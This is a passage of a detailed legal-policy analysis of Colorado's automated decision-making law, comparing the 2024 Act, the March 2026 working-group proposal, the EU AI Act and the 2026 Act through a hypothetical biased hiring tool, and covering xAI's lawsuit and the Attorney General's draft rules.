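The proposal made one exception for patients who could not afford their care. A hospital that used ADMT to decide who qualified for financial assistance had to explain the technology's role, list the types of information it relied on, and tell patients how to correct errors or request a review. But the hospital could do this in a general notice given in advance, so a patient who was refused might not receive an individual explanation.

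Insurers and health-care organizations still had to follow the draft when they used ADMT to hire or manage staff. The draft did not exempt lenders and schools, but it made compliance simpler for them. A lender could combine the new disclosures with the notice that federal credit law already required, and a school could use its existing procedures for student records.

### First reactions

Most of the business representatives were pleased. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce particularly liked the division of liability and the absence of a new right to sue, The Sum & Substance reported. Adam Burrows, the venture capitalist, told Coltrain and Klamann that the draft was "much more surgical" than the 2024 Act, which would have affected all the companies his firm works with, of which there are dozens. Roger Gose, who represented school administrators, said that most of what districts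 do would no longer require much paperwork. The Colorado Technology Association was more guarded and supported the draft on the basis of "targeted revisions", according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

Consumer groups were more cautious. Marissa Molina of the Community Economic Defense Project called the draft "real progress toward fairer technology accountability" and said that members would work to keep it centered on consumers. In April, Law Week Colorado reported that consumer advocates had reservations and thought the draft might need revisions, but they said little in public about which ones. Under the draft, they gained a serious definition of human review and the ban on shifting liability, but it removed every duty to look for discrimination before anyone was harmed.

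Brianna Titone, who sponsored the 2024 Act in the House, called the draft a good starting point. She said in StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state's 2024 law* that the group included no legislators because of open-meetings laws, and warned that the bill could still change a great deal.

Robert Rodriguez, the 2024 Act's main sponsor, was noncommittal at first but told Axios the next day he was willing to sponsor the bill. He said the group had "kept the framework" and was not "throwing the baby out with the bath water". Some lawyers saw a bigger change. Baum called the draft "a fundamental shift" from a European-style, risk-based law, and Mayer Brown thought it resembled privacy law more than it resembled the EU AI Act.

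The lawyers' description fits the draft better, but Rodriguez was judging the draft by different priorities. He had told The Colorado Sun that his "core values" were letting people know about the decision and giving them a chance to correct it. The draft mostly did both, and he had not listed impact assessments as a core value.

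## One hiring decision under the three models

A company with 300 employees advertises 20 warehouse jobs and receives 1,000 applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. It has bought a ranking tool from a software developer. The tool scores every application and forwards the top 210 (150 from men and 60 from women) to a recruiter. The company rejects the other 790 applicants, 450 men and 340 women, without anyone opening their applications. The tool takes off points for gaps in employment, which are more common among the women, but neither the company nor the developer has noticed.

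If the EU's high-risk rules, the 2024 Act and the March proposal each applied to this round of hiring, and neither business qualified for an exemption, all three would cover the tool. They differ mainly in whether they require anyone to look for the gap between men and women.

### The four-fifths guideline

The tool forwarded 25% of the men and 15% of the women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.6. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) enforces the US ban on job discrimination. Under its 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning an unequal effect on a group. To reach 0.8, the tool would have had to forward 80 women instead of 60.

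The guideline is only a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. If an employer had 20 male and 20 female applicants and forwarded five men and three women, the ratio would also be 0.6, but a difference of two people could easily be luck. With 1,000 applicants, a gap this large would turn up less than once in 5,000 rounds of hiring if sex made no difference to the scores.

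An employer can still justify the gap by validating the tool, for instance by showing that its scores predict how well people do the job. Under the guidelines, evidence good enough for a pass mark may not be good enough for a ranking. The company might be able to show that people with very low scores make poor warehouse workers, but it would also need evidence that an applicant who scores 80 is likely to do better than one who scores 70. It should also look for alternatives, and if the tool predicts performance about as well without the penalty for employment gaps, it should remove the penalty.

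Federal agencies usually look at the whole hiring process before they look at one step. If the company hired 12 men and 8 women, 2% of each group, the agencies would probably take no action over the ranking tool. A rejected woman could still sue over the tool, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that balanced final numbers are no defense to such a claim.

The guidelines may soon be repealed. The Justice Department concluded on 9 June 2026 that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage employers to take race into account. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to repeal its interpretive guidelines effective January 2027, and to end the related record-keeping duty through a slower process with public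 comment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the planned repeal to the White House for review.

After repeal, an applicant could still challenge the gap under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. If the applicant shows that a selection method causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Justice Department wants courts to presume that selection methods are job-related. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former officials replied that the Supreme Court has long enforced the law as written. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026) argued that the test for any screening device is still "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

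Burrows used to chair the EEOC. The agency's enforcement plan now shifts attention from disparate impact to intentional discrimination, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. The 340 rejected women would probably have to rely on a state agency or their own lawyers.

### Under the EU AI Act

The EU puts the main duty to look for bias on the developer, before it sells the tool. Testing for sex bias would be easier than testing for racial bias, because EU data-protection law does not give data on sex the special protection it gives data on race. If the developer compared men and women with similar skills, it could well find the tool's penalty for employment gaps.

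The AI Act has no four-fifths rule or other numerical limit, so the developer would first decide for itself how large a difference between men's and women's results was acceptable. It might also miss a difference if it tested the tool on recent graduates, because few of either sex would have gaps in their employment. The difference might then appear only when a warehouse company used the tool.

The company would have to monitor the tool and assign trained staff to oversee it, but no provision specifically requires a private employer to compare how often the tool forwards men and women. If the company or the developer found the gap after the sale and the system broke the rules, the developer would have to correct it. Unlawful sex discrimination would probably also count as a serious incident, which the developer must report to the authorities. Neither the company nor the developer would have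 to tell the 340 women about the gap.

All 1,000 applicants would learn that the company was using a high-risk system. The 790 who were rejected could ask for an explanation, and because nobody opened their files, the GDPR would probably also give them a right to have a person reconsider the decision. A woman might learn that a three-year break had lowered her score by 12 points, but not how other women had done. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge discriminatory decisions without knowing the reasons. That is true, but in this case the reasons for one rejection would only hint at discrimination, so she would also need the figures for women as a group.

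National authorities could fine the developer for not examining its data for bias, but a rejected applicant would have to sue under national equality law.

### Under Colorado's 2024 Act

The 2024 Act required both businesses to look for the gap. Both owed a duty of care, and the company also had to complete an impact assessment and a yearly review.

Even so, the company might have rejected the 340 women before anyone found the problem. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), as signed, required a company to assess each system it deployed but did not expressly require it to finish the assessment before first use. A newly installed tool also has no results to review. The yearly review should have caught the gap before many more rounds of hiring, because the calculation needs only four numbers. Employers should already be keeping records of applicants by sex under federal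 guidelines, and DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, advised federal contractors in June 2026 to treat their duty to collect such data as fully in effect.

After finding the gap, the company would have had to report it to the Attorney General only if the tool "has caused algorithmic discrimination", a term that covered only unlawful effects. The company could have decided that steady employment mattered for warehouse work, concluded that the gap was lawful and reported nothing. The developer had less discretion, because it also had to report discrimination that its own testing showed was only "reasonably likely".

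The company would still have taken a risk by staying silent. The Attorney General could have demanded the impact assessment, and a company that had recorded a ratio of 0.6 and done nothing would have had trouble proving that it had used reasonable care.

Each of the 790 rejected applicants would have received the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an opportunity to appeal. Correction would not have helped the women, since their employment records were accurate. An appeal might have helped them if the reviewer thought a break to raise children was irrelevant to warehouse work. If one in ten had appealed, the company would have had 79 appeals to consider.

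If the company had sent none of the 790 statements, the Attorney General could in theory have sought $15.8 million. The rejected women could have sued only under existing discrimination law.

### Under the March proposal

The March proposal did not require anyone to look for the gap. The developer had to disclose only the limitations it knew of, and the company could post its notice without examining the tool's results.

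The company would have had 30 days to tell each of the 790 applicants what role the tool had played. Applicants could have asked which product it was and, where commercially reasonable, requested human review. The company might have argued that reviewing 790 cases was not commercially reasonable.

Human review was the best chance for someone inside the company to notice the problem. Reviewers had to know the main factors behind the tool's scores, so a careful one who read 30 women's files could well have noticed that the tool kept lowering their scores for employment gaps. But the draft did not require the reviewer to tell anyone, count the cases or check the files of the other 310 rejected women.

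A rejected woman could still have sued under federal or Colorado discrimination law, and the disclosures would have helped her. Without them, she might never have known that software had rejected her. A lawyer who heard from ten women rejected by the same product at different companies would have had reason to suspect a pattern. To prove it, they would have needed the 25% and 15% figures, which the company could have withheld until a court ordered it to hand over its records.

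Each person in such a case can often recover only a small amount. Under Title VII, someone who proves disparate impact but not intentional discrimination can get remedies such as back pay, but not punitive damages or damages for distress. With only 20 jobs available, most of the 340 women would not have been hired even if the tool had been fair. Few lawyers would take the case for one applicant, so it would probably need a class action.

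The Attorney General could have acted if the company had failed to send its disclosures, but the gap itself would not have violated the new duties.

| | EU AI Act | 2024 Act | March proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed use, such as ranking job applicants | AI is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Output materially influences a consequential decision |
| Duties before use | Developer manages risks, checks for bias, tests and documents; employer assigns trained oversight | Both use reasonable care; developer describes its evaluation; employer runs a risk program and completes an impact assessment (no express deadline before first use) | Developer describes uses, data categories and known limitations |
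| Duties to the person | Notice; explanation on request | Notice; main reasons; correction; appeal, with human review if technically feasible | General notice; description of the tool's role; correction; human review if commercially reasonable |
| Reporting to the state | Serious incidents; registration in an EU database | Discrimination, within 90 days of discovery | None |
| Liability to applicants | National equality law | Existing discrimination law | Existing discrimination law, with fault divided between developer and employer |
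| Enforcement | National authorities; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches | Attorney General; up to $20,000 per violation | Attorney General; usually 90 days to cure first |

### What the proposal kept from the risk-based model

The March proposal covered AI systems based on the decisions they were used in, much as the risk-based laws do, and it kept separate duties for developers and deployers.

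The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's March 2026 proposal replaced the 2024 Act's "substantial factor" with "materially influence", which is closer to the wording of the EU's exception for systems that do not materially influence decisions. The group may not have copied the phrase from the EU, since lawyers use "material" in all kinds of statutes. But a company that already sorts its products under the EU's test would find Colorado's familiar.

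All three texts exempt "narrow procedural" tasks. The working group excluded tasks that produce a prediction or inference about a person from its exemption, and the EU's exclusion of systems that profile people has a similar effect. But the EU requires the developer to document and register its use of the exemption, while the March proposal would have let a company rely on the exemption without recording why it applied.

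Colorado's explanation after a rejection also resembles the EU's, since both cover the decision and the system's role in it. The EU's probably has to give more detail about why the company rejected someone, because it must include "the main elements of the decision taken" (reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). Colorado's would have reached more people, because the company would have had to send it to all 790 rejected applicants, while in the EU each person has to ask for it.

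However, this resemblance is weak evidence that Colorado kept the EU's model. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) notes that the European Commission's original proposal contained requirements for companies but no individual rights. The right to an explanation came later. Colorado's working group therefore kept something close to that later addition and dropped the kind of duty in the original proposal.

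### Whether "retreat" is the right word

People who call the change a retreat can point to the 340 women. The March proposal would have removed the legal duty that the 2024 Act placed on two businesses to look for the problem. Lawyers described the 2026 Act, which removed the same duties, in similar terms. The law firm Wiley, in *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026), wrote that Colorado had "scaled back its earlier risk-based framework". Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, contrasted the old law's steps to prevent discrimination with the new law's focus on notice.

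The timing strengthens this case. The working group relied on existing discrimination law to deal with biased tools while the federal government was losing interest in enforcing the part that covers unintended bias. A state that expected less federal enforcement had more reason to keep its own duty to check.

Others see the 2026 Act as a refinement of the 2024 Act. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) reported the law firm Mintz's finding that the new law covers a wider range of technology than the old one and focuses on how companies use it. Mintz also pointed out that a company might not escape the law just by keeping a person involved. If the recruiter in the example had glanced at all 1,000 applications in the order the tool ranked them, the tool would probably still have been covered.

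The best argument for this view is that the proposal did not legalize any discrimination. The 2024 Act's duty of care covered only unlawful discrimination, which would have remained unlawful under the proposal. The working group cut duplicated paperwork and added a proper definition of human review. But Mintz overstated the new law's requirements by describing it as a framework that requires organizations to assess potential harms, since neither the March proposal nor the 2026 Act contains a general duty to do so.

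Mayer Brown thought the proposal looked more like privacy law, and much in the proposal supports this. It applied only to technology that processes personal information, took much of its definition of "consumer" from the Colorado Privacy Act, and used that law's procedure for correcting data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) emphasized the 2026 Act's "enhanced consumer rights", and Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* also described the Act as a shift from prescriptive duties to disclosure and rights.

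But Colorado's privacy law also requires companies to assess some risky profiling before doing it. If the working group had adopted the whole privacy model and applied it to job applicants, the company in the example might have had to complete an assessment. US credit-reporting law is a closer comparison. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must say so, name the agency that supplied the report, and explain that the person can dispute errors. Like the March proposal's right to correct data, this helps people whose records are wrong more than people whom the scoring method treats unfairly.

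Another objection is that Colorado had no risk-based model to abandon. Apart from its duty to disclose chatbots, the 2024 Act regulated a single class of systems, defined by their role in certain kinds of decisions rather than by how likely each one was to cause harm. A well-tested hiring tool therefore had the same legal status as a bad one.

That is a fair criticism of anyone who calls the 2024 Act a small copy of the EU's four levels. But the March proposal can still be called a retreat, because it dropped the work that followed classification: finding discrimination risks, reducing them and checking again later. Both the Act and the proposal separated covered systems from the rest, so if tiers were enough to make a law risk-based, the proposal would qualify almost as well as the Act.

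"Retreat" is therefore accurate for the duties to find and reduce risk, which were the most important part of the 2024 Act for the women in this example. It is misleading about the law's scope, which stayed broad, and too harsh on the proposal's drafters, since some provisions they added would have helped applicants.

### Who has to find the discrimination

The EU gives most of this work to the developer, which makes sense when many employers buy the same tool, because the developer can test it once and fix it for everyone. The developer must also monitor the tool after selling it, which could allow it to combine results from different customers.

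Combining results matters because small employers often cannot see a pattern in their own numbers. Suppose the same 1,000 applicants had applied to 50 small companies, each with 12 male and 8 female applicants. The tool forwards three men at every company, one woman at 40 of them, and two women at the other ten. The totals are still 150 men and 60 women, but no single company has enough applicants to tell bias from chance. If these companies had fewer than 50 employees and met the other conditions, the 2024 Act would have excused them from impact assessments and yearly reviews, so the developer would have been the only business likely to find the problem. Under the March proposal, the developer would not have had to look for it either.

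The 2024 Act gave larger employers much of the work, even when many of them used the same tool. The working group had good reasons to reduce this work, but it could have kept a short yearly comparison of selection rates for employers with enough applicants. In the example, an employee with the right records could calculate the ratio in a few minutes. Only employers that found a worrying gap would need to investigate the cause, which would take longer.

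The March proposal would have left most of the work to rejected applicants and their lawyers, who have the least information and can start only after the harm. Some companies would have checked anyway to avoid being sued. The National Law Review advised employers to analyze their hiring data through their lawyers, because a candid internal study could otherwise be used as evidence against them. A company that followed this advice could find the gap and fix its own settings without telling the developer, so other employers could keep using the same tool with the penalty still in it.

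## The xAI lawsuit, Senate Bill 26-189 and the Attorney General's rules

On 9 April 2026, three weeks after the working group released its draft, xAI asked a federal court to block the 2024 Act. The company sells its large language model, Grok, to businesses as well as to the public. The governor, the Attorney General and the Act's sponsor had promised to revise the Act, but no legislator had yet introduced the draft, and the revision might not pass before the Act was due to take effect on 30 June.

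### xAI's six claims

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) covers only the duties of developers, because xAI did not consider itself a deployer. The company said that Grok would count as high-risk because customers use it in consequential decisions.

In its main claim, xAI argued that the First Amendment protects decisions about how to train Grok as expression, much as it protects a social media company's decisions about which posts to show. It said the duty of care would force it to retrain or restrict the model to suit Colorado's views on fairness, and that users would lose the answers Grok would otherwise have given. If a court agreed, Colorado would probably have to satisfy "strict scrutiny" by showing that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling goal.

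This free-speech argument seems strongest for a chatbot's answers about history or politics, which the duty of care barely affected. It is weaker for a score that a lender uses to refuse a loan, because discriminatory lending does not become protected speech when the lender puts the refusal in a letter.

xAI also overstated what the duty required. It wrote that every way of complying meant changing the training data, the model's internal workings or its fine-tuning, but one method it cited was to change the written instructions that the model receives. It could also have stopped selling Grok for uses such as ranking job applicants, since the duty covered only "intended and contracted uses", though that would have cost it customers.

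The second claim, against the disclosure duties, matters more for the future because the 2026 Act also relies on disclosure. The 2024 Act required developers to describe how they had tested for and reduced discrimination, and xAI called this compelled speech on a contested subject. Courts are more lenient when a state makes a business add plain, uncontroversial facts to its advertising, as the Supreme Court allowed in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). xAI replied that documents about bias testing are not advertising and that researchers disagree about how to measure bias. It suggested that Colorado test the models itself and publish the results. That could work for Grok, which anyone can use, but less well for a hiring tool that an employer has customized and outsiders cannot try.

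Two more claims concern interstate commerce. The 2024 Act applied to decisions about Colorado residents wherever the decisions were made. If a Coloradan visited a clinic in another state and the clinic used Grok in a medical decision, xAI could have been liable though nothing happened in Colorado. That is a fair criticism of the drafting but may not be enough to defeat the law. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to strike down state laws merely because they affect business elsewhere. xAI relied on a footnote about laws that regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state, but xAI has customers in Colorado.

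A court decides the other commerce claim by weighing a law's burden on interstate business against its local benefits. xAI called the benefits speculative, partly because existing laws prohibited "discriminatory outcomes" in the same areas. But in its free-speech claim, it had described many of those laws as aimed at intentional discrimination and objected that the 2024 Act also covered unintended effects. A court could hardly accept both arguments, though lawyers often plead inconsistent ones in case one fails.

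xAI also called the Act too vague to obey. It asked, for example, whether one complaint from a consumer would be a "credible report" of discrimination that a developer had to pass on. That is a reasonable question, and the Attorney General could have answered it in rules. The company's complaint about the term "reasonable care" is much weaker, because US courts have applied that standard to drivers, doctors and manufacturers for generations.

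xAI's last claim is that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection through its diversity exemption, which was for systems used only to widen a pool of applicants or customers. xAI argues that a developer could escape liability by building a model that favored some groups over others. This reads the exemption too broadly, since it would have covered advertising a job in more places but did not mention choosing among the people who applied.

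### The Justice Department's case

The US government asked to join the case on 24 April, and the judge agreed the same day. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the government a right to join equal protection cases that the US Attorney General certifies as important to the public. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) called the intervention the Trump administration's first use of litigation to limit state regulation of AI. The article attributed the free-speech argument to both xAI and the government, but the Justice Department (2026) described only an equal protection claim.

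The government's main theory was that the Act would make companies adjust their systems by race or sex. To support it, the government argued that hiring and student admissions are zero-sum, so a system that becomes more favorable to one group becomes less favorable to another, as PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* reported.

The arithmetic is right, because the tool in the warehouse example forwarded 210 applications, so forwarding more women would mean forwarding fewer men. But the same thing would happen if the developer removed an irrelevant penalty for employment gaps, which would still apply the same rule to men and women. The argument is stronger against a company that keeps the penalty and adds points to women's scores until the ratio reaches 0.8. The 2024 Act did not specify which approach companies should take, and the government assumed they would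 add points.

The government's other theory, which it called "authorized discrimination", attacked the same diversity exemption as xAI's last claim.

### The order of 27 April

On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado granted a joint motion by xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser to pause enforcement of the Act. This was not a temporary restraining order, which would have required xAI to convince a judge that it was likely to win and needed immediate protection. In its minute order, the court gave practical reasons, such as saving the parties the cost of litigation, and did not consider whether the Act was constitutional. MLex's headline, *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law approved* (2026), described the order correctly.

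Weiser gave up less than it might seem, because he did not intend to enforce the Act or any replacement until he had finished making rules, according to the joint motion quoted in Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026).

But the order also protects every company, and its protection depends on when a violation happens. Suppose a landlord sends none of the required notices from 1 January 2027, and on 1 April the court refuses xAI's request for an injunction. Unless the court changes the order, the Attorney General could never penalize the landlord for notices it failed to send before 16 April, even though the state had won on the injunction.

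Under the order, xAI's 28-day period for requesting the injunction begins only when final rules are adopted. Bloomberg Government reported that the passage of a new law would also start it, in which case xAI would have missed the deadline in June. The order does not cover what happens if xAI never files, so Weiser would presumably have to ask the court to lift the halt.

### Where the case stands

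The court has not ruled on any of the claims. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, last updated on 16 November 2026, shows only one development since April, a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

If xAI continues its lawsuit, it will probably have to rewrite its complaint. The 2026 Act drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption, which were the main targets of the free-speech and equal protection claims. The compelled disclosure claim could survive in a weaker form, because developers must still describe their products' known limitations and risks but no longer have to apply Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination. The objection to the law's reach outside Colorado could also survive, because the new law still protects Colorado residents without generally requiring that the decision take place in the state.

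xAI could also argue that Grok falls under the 2026 Act's exclusion for general chatbots not meant for consequential decisions. Its own complaint would make this difficult. To show that the 2024 Act threatened it, xAI told the court that business customers already used Grok to make consequential decisions and that it was signing up more in lending, insurance and housing.

### How the bill passed

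Senate President James Coleman and Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May, with less than two weeks left in the session. Brianna Titone, who sponsored the 2024 Act in the House, told Bloomberg Government that such a late start was "par for the course" for a complex subject like AI.

The bill had its first hearing on 5 May, before the Senate's business and technology committee. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) lists 23 witnesses, of whom 12 supported the bill, 10 wanted amendments, and one, who had facilitated the governor's working group, was neutral. A year earlier, none of the nine witnesses at the hearing on Rodriguez's repair bill supported it.

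The supporters included groups that had been on opposite sides for two years, such as the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Technology Association. Two labor groups and Consumer Reports asked for amendments, as did the Consumer Data Industry Association and Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, who had praised the March draft.

The committee adopted two amendments without objection and approved the bill 5 to 0. Both chambers then passed it by large majorities, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May. Titone, who had taken her name off the 2025 delay bill, is listed as a sponsor on the final text.

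### What legislators changed

The 2026 Act follows the March proposal closely, and most of the changes favor consumers slightly.

| | March proposal | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cure period | 90 days, with no end date | 60 days, ending on 1 January 2030 |
| Human review | Offered "if available" and where commercially reasonable | Deployer "shall provide" it on request where commercially reasonable |
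| Health-care providers | Largely exempt | Largely exempt, but only if they operate from a location in Colorado |
| Medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No separate exemption | Exempt |
| Reports to legislators on enforcement | None | Yearly from January 2028 |

The Attorney General has to offer the 60-day cure period only if he thinks a cure is possible. A landlord who forgot to send explanations can send them late, but one who failed to offer human review may not be able to cure that once somebody else has moved into the apartment.

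The yearly reports must give the number of cases the Attorney General brought, cure periods he offered and cure periods companies missed, with separate figures for developers and deployers. These figures would help legislators judge whether the cure period works. However, the subsection that contains both the cure period and the reporting duty expires on 1 January 2030. Unless legislators extend it, they will get only two reports, in January 2028 and January 2029. The first may contain little if the xAI order blocks enforcement for part of 2027.

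Legislators removed the words "if available" from the provision on human review. Landlords can no longer refuse a review just because they have no process for it, but they can still argue that providing one would be commercially unreasonable.

The narrower health-care exemption mainly affects telehealth. A company whose doctors treat Coloradans by video from Texas would have to send the ordinary notices and explanations, while a hospital in Denver would not. The device exemption is broader, covering any medical device subject to FDA oversight and any research by drug and device makers that the agency oversees. FDA oversight should help catch unsafe devices, but it does not give patients the 2026 Act's right to have a person reconsider a decision. Neither exemption extends to the Act's section on liability, so a hospital or device maker can still be held partly liable in a discrimination case.

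Legislators gave the Attorney General's office $46,190 to carry out the Act in its first budget year, assuming it would need less than half of one full-time employee. That could be realistic while the office cannot enforce the law, but it would be very little for investigating employers, lenders and landlords across the state.

### The power to make rules

Parts of the 2026 Act took effect as soon as Polis signed it, so that the Attorney General could start work on the rules. The list of those parts seems to contain a drafting mistake. It includes section 6-1-1706(6), on adding parties to a lawsuit, but not section 6-1-1706(5), which contains the power to clarify "materially influence". Read literally, the Act does not grant that power until 1 January 2027, the day the rules are supposed to take effect.

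This probably won't matter, because the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft published on 11 August, also relies on the general rulemaking power that the state's consumer protection law gives the Attorney General. But a company that dislikes the definition could raise the point in court.

The August draft covered the 2026 Act and the state's new chatbot law. Several law firms thought the draft required more than companies might expect from the statute. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warned of extra operational work. Byte Back (2026) noted that the draft extended duties to "midstream" developers, presumably companies that adapt someone else's system before it reaches the deployer.

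The office invited comments by 4 September and promised a revised draft by 23 September, according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026). The revision came out on 6 October, leaving the public 20 days to respond before the hearing and comment deadline on 26 October.

### When a system "materially influences" a decision

In August the office had asked the public to choose between a lower and a higher threshold for this test. Fisher Phillips told employers in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) that the choice would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools. The October draft uses the higher threshold, which excludes any output that was not a substantial factor. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the higher threshold on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing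 the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

But the October draft also lets the Attorney General presume that an output materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was "consistent with the outcome". The presumption applies if a recruiter sees that the tool gave an applicant 38 out of 100 and then rejects the applicant, but not if the rejected applicant scored 95.

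The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision. The evidence might show that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information about the applicant, or that the company consistently applied a fixed requirement, such as a forklift license.

Crenshaw objected that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. Because a careful recruiter and an accurate tool will often agree, Crenshaw argued, the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". They do often agree, and agreement alone does not prove that the score mattered. But the presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence, and the employer has the recruiter's notes. Without the presumption, the Attorney General would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking. An employer that cannot rebut it has to give the applicant the notice, explanation and chance of review that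 the Act requires, but failing to rebut it is not itself a violation. The presumption mainly burdens companies whose staff make up their own minds but keep no record of doing so.

The presumption might not apply to the 790 rejected applicants in the warehouse example, because nobody looked at their scores. The employer would still be covered, because the tool alone determined who reached the recruiter.

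The Chamber also wants the rules to exclude software that applies fixed criteria set by people, arguing that such software has no discretion of its own. That makes sense for the forklift license, but it would leave a large gap in the rules if the fixed criterion could itself be a score. Software that rejects every tenant who scores below 60 would be excluded because it has no discretion, even though the score determines who is rejected.

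### What companies would have to disclose

Under the October draft, a deployer would have to name the sources of the personal data it used, including specific data brokers, courts, schools and employers. Crenshaw argued that the statute requires only categories of sources, such as "public records". The Act's wording does not support this very well, because it lists "types, categories, and sources" separately. Naming the sources would also help people correct errors. An applicant whose file contains somebody else's eviction can do little with the words "public records", but if they know which data broker supplied the record, they can try to fix it before the next landlord sees it.

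The Chamber has a better case against another part of the same rule, which presumes that a deployer knows where its vendors and data brokers got their information. The Act requires a deployer to disclose sources only to the extent that the developer gives it the necessary information. A small landlord who buys a screening score may be unable to find out where the data broker behind the score got an address.

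The October draft also treats final scores, rankings and predictions as personal data that the company must give a person on request, although the person still has no right to have them corrected. Crenshaw warned that people could use the scores to work out how a model functions and then cheat it. This is a serious concern for fraud detection, but the Act already exempts technology used for fraud prevention. One hiring score reveals very little about the model behind it, and although hundreds would reveal more, comparing them might also let outsiders discover that a tool gives lower scores to women who took time off to raise children.

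If somebody else holds the data, the deployer would have 15 days to send the person a list of every third party that has it, with what each one holds and how to contact them about it. The Chamber asked that deployers get 45 days, the limit elsewhere in the same rule, and have to name only the company that supplied the data directly. A deployer that buys from one vendor could easily meet the 15-day deadline, but one that buys data through several layers of brokers might not be able to.

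### Human review

Fisher Phillips reported that the August draft set out who may conduct a human review and what records an employer must keep to prove it took place. Crenshaw called the October version too prescriptive, arguing that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision.

That leaves out much of the statute's definition, which comes from the March proposal and also covers the evidence a reviewer must consider. The Attorney General therefore has a good basis for detailed rules, such as what a reviewer must read before confirming a rejection.

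A clear definition of "commercially reasonable" would help applicants more than standards for a review would, because those standards don't help anyone whose landlord or employer never has to offer a review.

### The timetable and the two sets of critics

Business groups at the October hearing, including technology companies and banks, asked for more time and raised possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wanted companies to get at least 12 months to comply after publication of the final rules or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. It also asked the Attorney General's office to estimate what compliance would cost.

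The Attorney General's office had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw was right that this statement does not bind the Attorney General. But the legislature set the start date of 1 January 2027, and the Attorney General probably cannot change it by rule. Companies also have more protection than the Chamber's comments suggest, because the order in the xAI case prevents enforcement for now, and after that most companies would have 60 days to fix a first violation. The request for a cost estimate is easier to defend, especially since the best-known figures about the 2024 Act rested on assumptions rather than measurements.

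The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. The three groups called the proposed rules a positive step but objected to provisions that deployers could use to evade their responsibilities. Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, testified at the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

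The higher threshold for material influence gives that concern some support. Suppose a recruiter has full authority over hiring, reads every application, and also looks at the tool's scores. The employer could argue that the scores were only a minor factor. If its records supported this, rejected applicants would have no right to an explanation or a review, even though some might have been hired if the recruiter had never seen a score. The Chamber and EPIC both criticized the rules, but a change that satisfied one on this point would make the other's complaint worse.

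The Chamber expected the final rules to come only shortly before the 1 January deadline, and they could differ from the October draft on any of these points.

### Whether the rules restore any lost duties

The Attorney General cannot use these rules to bring back the duty of care, the risk-management program or the impact assessment, because the 2026 Act contains no underlying duty to look for discrimination. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), from the Attorney General's own office, describes the Act in terms of documents for deployers and notices and disclosures for consumers.

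In August, the Attorney General's office asked about making developers report their test results. This came closest to a testing requirement, but a developer could comply with such a rule without testing anything.

The rules could, however, make it easier for other people to look for discrimination. If the right to see one's own score survives, a lawyer for the rejected women in the warehouse example could ask 30 of them to request their scores, then compare those scores with the women's work histories. If those with employment gaps consistently scored lower, that would be a good reason to sue. The lawyer would still need the men's results to prove a disparate impact, and would probably have to get them from the employer through a court.

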